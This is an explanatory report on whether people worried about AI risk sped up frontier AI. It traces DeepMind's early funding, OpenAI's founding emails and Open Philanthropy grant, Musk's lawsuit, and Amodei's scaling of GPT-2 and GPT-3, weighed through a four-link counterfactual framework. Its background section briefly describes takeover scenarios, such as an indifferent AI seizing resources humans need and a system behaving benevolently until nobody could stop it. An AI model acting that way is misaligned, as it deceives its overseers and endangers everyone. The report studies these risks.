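# Safety-motivated recruits who ended up advancing frontier AI capabilities

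## What is claimed, and what would show it

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), above all the danger that a very capable system could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Since about 2010, many people who worried about that danger have founded, funded or joined the companies that build the most capable systems. In August 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen that he feared machines smarter than humans would wipe us out, according to a listener's blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). That same year he invested in DeepMind, a young company that wanted to build such machines, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres recounts in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024).

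In this report, *capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work enables them to do more. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models among the most capable of their time; the most relevant here are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling* means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. A *safety-motivated recruit* is someone who entered AI work, or funded it, largely out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI, judging by what they said or did at the time.

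Critics make two claims about these recruits and often conflate them. The weak claim is that some people who feared AI sped up its development. The strong claim is that recruiting people to work on AI risk has done more harm than good.

People who agree on little else accept the weak claim. Torres, a hostile critic, writes that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than the people who warn that it will kill us. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can.) Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing capabilities at all three labs. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg about the claim, and Legg said he thought DeepMind had accelerated capabilities,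 though perhaps only "a bit".

Torres, Ngo and *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* differ on the strong claim. Torres comes close to making it, calling the movements that spread the warnings the greatest danger underlying the race. Ngo is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he does not trust himself to do. He does argue that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power. *A brief list* accepts the weak claim, saying that safety activity contributed "to varying extents" to the founding of all three labs, but mildly rejects the strong one, saying that the field does not seem to have done net harm so far. People who want AI to arrive sooner can also accept the weak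 claim and be pleased about it.

### Why people feared advanced AI

The worry predates the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a clever enough machine could redesign itself to be cleverer, and that repeating this would soon make it far more intelligent than any human. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), written for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why that might go badly.

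They expected the danger to come from indifference rather than malice. A system with almost any goal can use energy and raw materials, which humans need to survive, and a powerful enough system that did not care about humans would take them. Such a system might also act benevolently until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour early on would be poor evidence of safety. The change could also be sudden. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected software to be the bottleneck, so whoever found the right program might also find plenty of hardware ready to run many fast copies of it. Researchers and governments would then have little time to work out safety measures.

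The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known illustrations. In one, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computing material, people included. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the subject, clarifies a point that many critics missed, which is that the machine understood its programmers and pursues exactly the goal they gave it, but the goal was flawed. Sam Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post written before OpenAI existed, makes the comparison that an AI could destroy us without malice, just as we wash our hands without bearing any ill will towards bacteria.

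GiveWell called the timing of advanced AI highly uncertain and cited a survey in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person. The case for acting rested on the high stakes and on how few people were working on the problem. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. With budgets that small, one more able researcher or donor looked like a large addition.

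The subject then became respectable quite quickly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and made the best-seller list. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called this curious for such a dense book. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that distributed it, received more than 300 applications asking for nearly ten times as much.

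### Research, money, and a place in the companies

Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that stopping AI development by law would work, because the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. On this view, if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it made sense to try to influence how. This belief has since given people a reason to get involved and an answer when others accused them of speeding AI up.

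Research was the earliest route into the field. The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to build what it called Friendly AI, a system that would keep its good intentions as it modified itself, and it hoped to attract outside talent through fellowships and its annual Singularity Summits. Even this research was closely tied to building the system. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's formal mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early series of essays on strategy, still lists "forming a Friendly AI team" as an option.

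Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were key funders of the early organisations. Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in June 2015 that if he were president he would commit public money to AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports both remarks and a third, that AI would most likely end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Unlike an institute funded by grants, a company has to make something people will pay for, and an investor's money helps it do so whatever the investor intended.

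The remaining route was to found or join one of the companies. Torres, who is unsympathetic to the reasoning, describes it as the view that if AGI is coming anyway, it is better for the first one to come from people who take the danger seriously. Legg has been interested in the subject for more than two decades, according to TIME. He told Patel that DeepMind always had an AGI safety group and that he hoped this had given the field some credibility. The work started slowly, and the first person DeepMind hired for it, in about 2013, would do it only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career.

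Some people doubted this route from the start. When OpenAI announced that it aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole" by spreading AI widely, *Should AI Be Open*, an essay reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, compared this to well-meaning elites sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb.

In 2015 Dario Amodei was advising GiveWell on which technical problems safety researchers should tackle, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic.

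### Four links

Before anyone's career counts as evidence against careers in AI risk, four things have to be true of it.

1. Concern about catastrophic risk moved the person at the time.
2. Their work, or their money, advanced capabilities.
3. The advance would not have come as soon without them.
4. The harm of the speed-up exceeded the good they did.

The weak claim requires links 1 to 3 to hold for some people. The strong claim also requires link 4 and a sum of the effects of everyone the field recruited, including those who never worked at a frontier lab.

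In an invented case, Marta, a physics graduate, reads *Superintelligence* in 2014 and turns down a job at a bank to join a frontier lab. There she writes software that lets the lab train a model on ten times as many chips as before, and the lab releases a much stronger model the next year. She also starts a small team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. The claim that she worsened the problem she came to solve could fail at any step from her motive to the effect of her work, even though the case looks clear.

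The claim fails at link 1 if a recruit wrote about salary and interesting mathematics in her 2014 emails and first mentioned a fear of extinction in a 2023 interview. Mixed motives are more likely, and harder to judge. Ngo, who was already an alignment researcher when he joined OpenAI, says the pull of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he joined. The definition of a safety-motivated recruit depends on the word "largely", and two fair-minded people could classify the same person differently.

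Link 2 fails if the software did not contribute to the stronger model. The lab's managers may have shelved it, and the model may have improved because of better data someone else collected. Evidence that a recruit worked at a company that advances capabilities is therefore not enough to show that the recruit advanced them.

Link 3 concerns the *counterfactual*: what would have happened if a person or group had not acted as they did. If a rival lab published equivalent software two months after Marta finished hers, she brought the advance forward by at most two months, however good her work was. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway, and Legg thinks it is often high in AI. He told Patel that researchers who are about to publish often find that someone else has a very similar idea coming out. Because replaceability is a matter of degree, the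 answer to link 3 is more often a length of time than a yes or no.

Two counterfactuals are easy to confuse. One removes Marta from the lab, and the other removes only the book that persuaded her. If she would have joined the same lab without the book, because she liked neural networks, then she sped AI up but the people who warned her about it did not. That would be consistent with the weak claim but not with the strong claim, which is about what recruiting does.

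Assessing link 4 also means counting the good a recruit does. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous systems are nine years off, so alignment would be finished a year too late. Marta's software brings those systems a year closer, to eight years off, but her tests save alignment researchers three years, so they need only seven. Alignment would now be finished with a year to spare, and her case does not count against AI risk careers. This is *differential progress*, advancing safety by more than one advances capabilities, and Ngo describes it as the alignment community's plan. If her tests had saved only six months, alignment would need nine and a half years with eight available, and she would have made things worse.

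Real cases lack such figures, and several things complicate the calculation. Safety work can be replaceable too. GiveWell worried in 2015 that others would do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. Speeding up AI progress may also do less harm than it seems to if the alternative was an *overhang*, a build-up of unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could make later progress abrupt. The remaining question is the *sign* of a career, meaning whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works on AI risk, acknowledges how little anyone knows about it. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* reproduces remarks in which he rates the odds that such work does good as worse than 51 to 49 and says he has to live with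 the possibility that his own impact will be negative.

### Which evidence bears on which link

Link 1 calls for documents from the time, such as letters, blog posts and dated interviews. Altman's post is useful because he wrote it before he had an AI company to defend, but a public warning can also raise its author's standing, so private papers are better. Later testimony can tell us more because participants can explain their reasons, but by then they also know how things turned out. Ngo goes further and says that people inside the labs engaged in "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals". If he is right, their testimony is least reliable on link 3.

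Experiments can provide evidence about link 2 by comparing a model trained with a technique to one trained without it, which measures what the technique added. They provide almost no evidence about link 3, because even if the effect is large, other groups may have been about to find the same technique. Assessing link 3 requires near-simultaneous discoveries, records of what rivals were already working on, or explicit models of how much later the advance would have come.

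Comparisons between companies help with link 4 if labs with many safety-minded staff behave differently from labs with few. These comparisons are hard to interpret, because a lab that was already careful will attract more safety-minded people.

Career data and surveys provide little evidence about whether any one case passes the test, but they can help show whether the cases support the strong claim. The best-known recruits founded companies or built famous models, while people who spent the same ten years on an obscure safety problem at a nonprofit are usually left out of lists of examples. Without a count of both groups, a critic could find many cases that pass all four links and still not know the overall effect of recruiting.

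## Historical documents: the founding and funding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg wrote about the danger of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that even a small chance of one arriving in the foreseeable future made it prudent to prepare. In 2011 he wrote on the blog LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a remark Torres quotes in Salon. When the LessWrong interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe people out, Legg said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

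These statements leave little doubt that Legg was worried, but they are weaker evidence that he started the company because of that worry. Around 2000 he had worked for Webmind, a start-up that aimed to build a thinking machine, so his wish to build AGI is at least as old as his published warnings. He also wrote to SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute created in 2001. People in that circle often both wanted AGI and feared it. According to Salon, the list's advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI starts to redesign itself.

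### The first backers of DeepMind

Legg's partners were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would take them seriously. Peter Thiel had co-founded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006, and Legg and Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. According to a Millicosm *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the event and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. According to Torres, Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion and asked for money there, which is compatible with the review's account. Hassabis has said that he first asked Thiel, a strong chess player, why the bishop and the knight balance each other so well, and that this earned him a chance to pitch. DeepMind's first company accounts start on 23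 September 2010, a few weeks after the Summit.

Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) reconstructs three rounds of investment before the sale to Google:

- £2 million in February 2011
- £15 million around the turn of 2012
- £25 million in 2013

Torres puts Thiel's offer at $1.85 million, which would be a little over half of the first round at the exchange rates then. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, later became the largest shareholder. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, citing a return in the British company register, reports that the firm held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares (27%) at the time of the sale, and Hassabis held 3,435,605 (21%).

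Thiel was an early donor to AI safety, so he knew the argument that AI was dangerous. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to call DeepMind too mainstream in 2012. These known reasons are an investor's and don't concern catastrophe, so on this evidence Thiel is a doubtful example of a safety-motivated recruit.

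Tallinn is a much better example. He gave his Copenhagen warning in August 2011, and his fund joined DeepMind's second round soon afterwards, then its third. Torres credits him with "a crucial role in sparking and fueling the AGI race". Tallinn has since corrected a writer who named him and Thiel as DeepMind's funders, pointing out that he missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. At a sale price of £400 million, that stake was worth about £4 million. He also advised the company, and his reputation as an engineer may have reassured other investors, but his shareholding was small.

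Elon Musk invested about $5 million in DeepMind, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had not invested for the return but to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous. He said this five months after Google bought the company, which makes it slightly weaker evidence of why he invested, but it fits Isaacson's account of his conversations with Hassabis in 2012.

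These figures make the weak claim less dramatic than critics suggest. DeepMind raised £42 million, and the two backers with a documented fear of AI supplied only a modest part of it. The safety community probably contributed more through the Summit, where the founders met the man who made the first large investment. Altman similarly wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the range of respectable opinion. Torres says Altman was partly trolling Yudkowsky, but the introduction Mallaby describes supports Altman's claim.

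The money let DeepMind hire researchers and work for three years without having to sell a product. In December 2013 the company published a paper describing a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from screen pixels and beat a human expert at three of them. Google bought DeepMind the next month.

### Safety terms in the sale to Google

Press reports put the price Google paid for DeepMind at between $400 million and $650 million. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but DeepMind was short of money and he disliked spending time raising it. Facebook had also been in talks to buy the company.

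DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and not to use DeepMind's work for military purposes. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, likewise describes safety as a formal condition of the deal. Neither side published the contract, so outsiders know the terms only from the negotiators and the journalists they spoke to.

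Neither protection lasted. The ethics board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX, and Google never announced its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance from its public AI principles. Hassabis and another executive signed the post explaining why.

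Legg's position weakened too. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, Hassabis had almost all the executive power and Legg seemed "somewhat sidelined". Legg had recently founded a team for AGI safety and a secretive team for building AGI, and some staff called the second one the "danger team". Both found it hard to recruit, because few people at DeepMind took AGI so seriously. The danger team built a large virtual world in which artificial agents were meant to acquire intelligence by hunting and eating each other, and as far as Ngo knows, nothing came of it. Legg, a founder who feared AGI, had set people to work directly on building it, but this effort may have advanced capabilities very little.

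Hassabis kept warning about AI while he built it. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls an interview from November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, in which Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things". He has since told Mallaby that he is succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition with China makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed an American-led watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. He had also asked for outside restraint in 2014, so it would be unkind to call this hypocrisy. But the safety terms were the main thing DeepMind's founders got in exchange for handing their company to Google, one of the richest firms in the world, and those terms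 restrained Google very little.

### The emails that led to OpenAI

Musk, an investor in DeepMind, tried and failed to stop its sale to Google in 2014. By then he regarded Google as a danger because he distrusted its co-founder Larry Page, who, by Musk's account, had accused him of favouring his own species over digital life.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

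A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which Altman said seemed the safest version of the future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it. The plan contained the argument Yudkowsky and colleagues had made in 2010, that prohibition would fail, but it also proposed beating a named company to general AI, which they had not.

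OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had a smaller figure in mind, but Musk insisted on the billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not, though he did not have to honour that promise in full. OpenAI has said that as a nonprofit it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. In 2016 the lab spent about $11 million, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for a staff of 52.

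Musk still feared Google after OpenAI was founded. In early 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news. The same fear led OpenAI to seek more money and a commercial structure. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company and fell out over who would run it. In September 2017 Brockman and the research chief, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship and that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. Musk argued that only a merger with his car company, Tesla, could provide a counterweight to Google, and he left the board in February 2018. In December 2018 he told the others that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

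The emails are a selective record, because each side released those that helped its case. Musk's lawyers attached many of them to his complaint, and OpenAI published others to show that he too had wanted a for-profit. They are still far better evidence of motive than interviews from 2023, because the writers were trying to persuade each other and had no product to defend. Altman's letter of May 2015 is the hardest to interpret. He may have written it because he feared AI, or because he wanted to run an AI company and knew what Musk feared.

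### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was eight times the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the same year, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

Open Philanthropy explained in its public write-up that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI and little from the money, since OpenAI already had far larger pledges. It hoped the partnership would let people worried about catastrophic risk shape the lab's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

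If Open Philanthropy was right that its money mattered little to OpenAI, the grant cannot have accelerated the lab very much either, so its importance depends on the board seat that came with it. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. He was back within five days, and she left the board. The board had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but the influence bought with the 2017 grant could not match the pressure when nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him and Microsoft, the lab's main investor, offered to hire them.

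### Early objections

Several critics saw the problem early, including Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who published *Should AI Be Open* within a week of OpenAI's launch. He argued that openness would be dangerous if AI improved very quickly once it reached human level. In that case, a careful scientist who was ahead of a reckless one could keep her results private and use her lead to make the system safe. If she published everything, the reckless scientist would catch up at once and have no reason to wait. Openness would protect against one company controlling AI, but it would also remove the time needed to make AI safe. Alexander acknowledged that OpenAI's founders might consider a monopoly the greater danger, but he worried that they seemed to be making this tradeoff when nobody knew how to control such a system.

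Someone forwarded the essay to Musk, and in January 2016 Sutskever replied to it in an email that OpenAI later published. He conceded the point about a fast takeoff and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that sharing the science was good for recruiting in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". Less than a month after the launch, two of the founders had privately accepted part of the objection. They responded by planning to publish less, and nobody in the exchange suggested going more slowly.

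Ben Hoffman, a writer who had worked at GiveWell, objected to the lab's existence in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He wrote that people had warned that AI was dangerous, some of those who heard the warning had founded or funded DeepMind, and others had then feared DeepMind enough to found OpenAI. Each step seemed reasonable to the people taking it but added a competitor. He argued that if safety work needs time, another well-funded lab leaves less of it. In a second essay he turned to Open Philanthropy's grant, which some people had called a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the pledged billion. Hoffman thought the low price was a warning. He reasoned that an organisation that gives a board seat to a funder whose money it does not need is getting something else in return, and he suspected that it was the good name of the people most worried about AI.

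The dates support the order of Hoffman's sequence, although Thiel, DeepMind's largest outside backer, does not fit it well. Hoffman's second argument has held up even better, because Open Philanthropy itself said the money was not the point. Few people took up either argument at the time. Ngo counts only a handful of discussions before ChatGPT and admits that he strongly downvoted one of them, by Adam Shimi, for fear of alienating OpenAI.

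### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (The Daily Record, 2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million and then turning the charity into a business. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his gifts came with no conditions and that the lab had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (The Decoder, 2026). Musk had helped fund DeepMind in 2012 and had later founded OpenAI to oppose it.

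On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept its founding promises or that it broke them.

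Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but as of August 2026 the judge had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he feared a monopoly, and his remaining claims concern competition. He and xAI, his competing AI company, say that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals over investment, technology and computing power to shut out rivals. The judge has doubted these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, and she appointed a mediator in July. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over its arrangement with Apple, with a jury trial due on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

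### Tallinn's second thoughts, and two more companies

Tallinn invested in AI companies on the theory that an investor who cared about safety could push a company towards caution from the inside. In March 2023 he signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, asking labs to pause the training of their strongest systems for six months. The following month he told the news site Semafor that he no longer thought his approach had worked. By then he had also led an early funding round for Anthropic, which he described as good to have because it focused on safety, but also as "proliferation".

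People seldom volunteer that their own strategy failed, so this admission is more credible than a defence would be. But it is about his influence, and doesn't show whether his money made AI arrive sooner. An investor with 1% of a company can fail to make it careful and also have no effect on its speed.

Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and four months later he announced xAI. He justified the company partly on safety grounds, saying that an AI built to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. By 2024 xAI had raised $6 billion. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence that June. The company promised at launch to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, a plan based on differential progress. It raised $1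 billion within three months, before it had a product. These sums matter for judging the early backers, because by 2024 a famous researcher with safety concerns and no product could raise about fifteen times what DeepMind had needed in its first three years.

### Would others have paid?

Documents are good evidence of who feared what, who paid, and in what order these things happened. They are much weaker evidence on link 3, because a share register doesn't show who would have invested if the actual investors hadn't.

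DeepMind's investors probably became easier to replace over time. According to Startup-Book, few venture capitalists in 2010 would consider a start-up with such ambitions and no business plan, so the first £2 million may have been hard to replace. Torres thinks that without the Summit, DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". A delay is much more plausible than DeepMind never starting. By late 2012 the shares were too expensive for Thiel, which means that other people were willing to pay the price. The company raised its largest round the next year, and then two of the biggest firms in the world wanted to buy it. Tallinn and Musk invested during this later period, and if neither had, someone else would very likely have bought their shares.

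Musk has claimed to be the reason OpenAI exists. His name helped with recruiting, and he pressed for the billion-dollar announcement. But Altman brought him the idea, and by OpenAI's figures other donors gave at least twice as much as he did. There would also have been reason to fear Google without DeepMind, since Google had its own large research group and in 2013 had bought the start-up of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which included Sutskever. Unpublished papers could settle some of this: the refusals Hassabis received before he met Thiel, the offers DeepMind turned down in 2013, and any list of people Altman meant to approach if Musk said no.

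## Historical documents: the team that scaled GPT and founded Anthropic

Tallinn and Musk contributed money that other investors could probably have replaced, while Dario Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI contributed their work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on which Amodei was lead author, turned worries about advanced AI into projects for ordinary machine-learning researchers. Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and co-led the work that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021, he and several of the people who had built those models founded Anthropic. The weak claim should be true of this group if it is true of anyone.

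### A model people could talk to

OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018), a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. It attracted little notice, but Amodei had a use for it. In 2017 one of his teams had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. He wanted to apply the same method to human values, which requires a system that can follow what people say, but GPT-1 was too weak for that. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, who later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), that he wanted a model strong enough that "we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

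On this reasoning, safety research could not get far without a more capable model, so building one counted as safety work. *What just happened?* quotes a similar account that Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Mallaby. He said the team struggled for a while to get models to obey instructions and then thought "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei also gave Hao a broader reason. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, so he looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties and hoped to prepare by handling those.

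Amodei had other motives too. According to *What just happened?*, he wrote a long, unreleased document around 2018 arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that computing power matters more to AI progress than clever ideas. Ngo also understands that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. There is good evidence that Amodei feared advanced AI (link 1), but someone without that fear would have made many of the same decisions if they thought scaling was the fastest path to AGI and wanted to get there first.

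For GPT-2, Radford collected a larger and more varied body of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but, citing possible misuse, waited about nine months to release the full version. GPT-2 could summarise a passage and answer some questions, although it had been trained only to predict words. Many sceptics at OpenAI changed their minds, and Amodei began to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI.

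Accounts differ on whether Paul Christiano, who had done the most to develop training from human feedback, supported the scaling. Mallaby's book lists him with Amodei and Irving as favouring aggressive scaling, which it calls the starting gun of a destabilising race. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy inside the company. Christiano's denial is plausible, but it came years later. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that he looked for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there and found only an endorsement of its safety team.

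### Ten thousand chips

OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous, which made it awkward to build a more powerful model. According to Hao, Amodei argued that the company should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make the model safe. This resembles Scott Alexander's argument for secrecy.

The chips came from Microsoft, whose co-founder Bill Gates was the last person there still opposed to investing in OpenAI. Gates was unimpressed by the lab's game-playing programs and its robotic hand. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers showed him an enlarged version of the safety team's GPT-2, and he softened enough for the $1 billion deal to go through. The money paid for the next language model.

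As part of its investment, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 V100s, Nvidia's best chips for training at the time. Most researchers then considered a few dozen chips large scale, but Amodei wanted to train a single model on all 10,000. Some colleagues doubted that it would work. Others wanted smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei got his way and soon became vice-president of research.

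*AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, puts GPT-3's training at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a V100 chip performs about 30 trillion useful operations a second, one would have needed more than 300 years. Ten thousand could have done it in less than two weeks.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any previous model of its type. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper announcing it, reported that the model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Sometimes it performed nearly as well as systems trained specifically for the task. The paper's first author, Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic.

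Amodei's plan would work only if rivals did not learn how to copy the model and OpenAI did not hurry to sell it. OpenAI published the paper, including the method, in May 2020 and offered other companies access to GPT-3 in June. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had treated the Microsoft deal and the release as settled while letting dissenters believe they had a say. He may have misled them, but a plan that required a company short of money to hold back its best product was fragile under any chief executive.

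### The scaling laws

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, reported that language models improved predictably with size. The paper measured improvement by a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law as the model, its training data or the computing power grew, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range.

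For model size, the law is:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The other two numbers come from fitting the curve to experiments. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.60 for one with GPT-3's 175 billion. At 2.30, the model is about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between ten equally likely options, and at 1.60, between five. Making the model 117 times larger therefore halves its uncertainty, provided it also gets enough data and training.

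These returns diminish, since each doubling of the model lowers the loss by only about 5%. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power was to train very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that links this advice to GPT-3, reports that the best model size grows as computing power raised to 0.73, and the best amount of data as computing power raised to 0.27. By this rule, a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model more than five times larger but not quite double its data.

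Before this paper, a lab that spent a hundred times more on one model was largely gambling. The paper's formula let labs use small experiments to estimate how well a large model would predict text, though not which new abilities would appear. This gave managers and investors a reason to spend, and Ngo says the paper did a lot to make academic researchers aware that AGI was plausible. Four of its ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic.

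Ngo originally cited the paper as proof that Amodei would not hold back even work that so directly accelerated AI capabilities. Readers of *What just happened?* objected that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one said a well-placed source had told him some years earlier that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim, though he remained puzzled about how the paper could be published over the objections of its senior author, who also led the team. Amodei's opposition is hearsay. If it is true, it reflects better on his intentions, but every other lab could still read the paper from January 2020.

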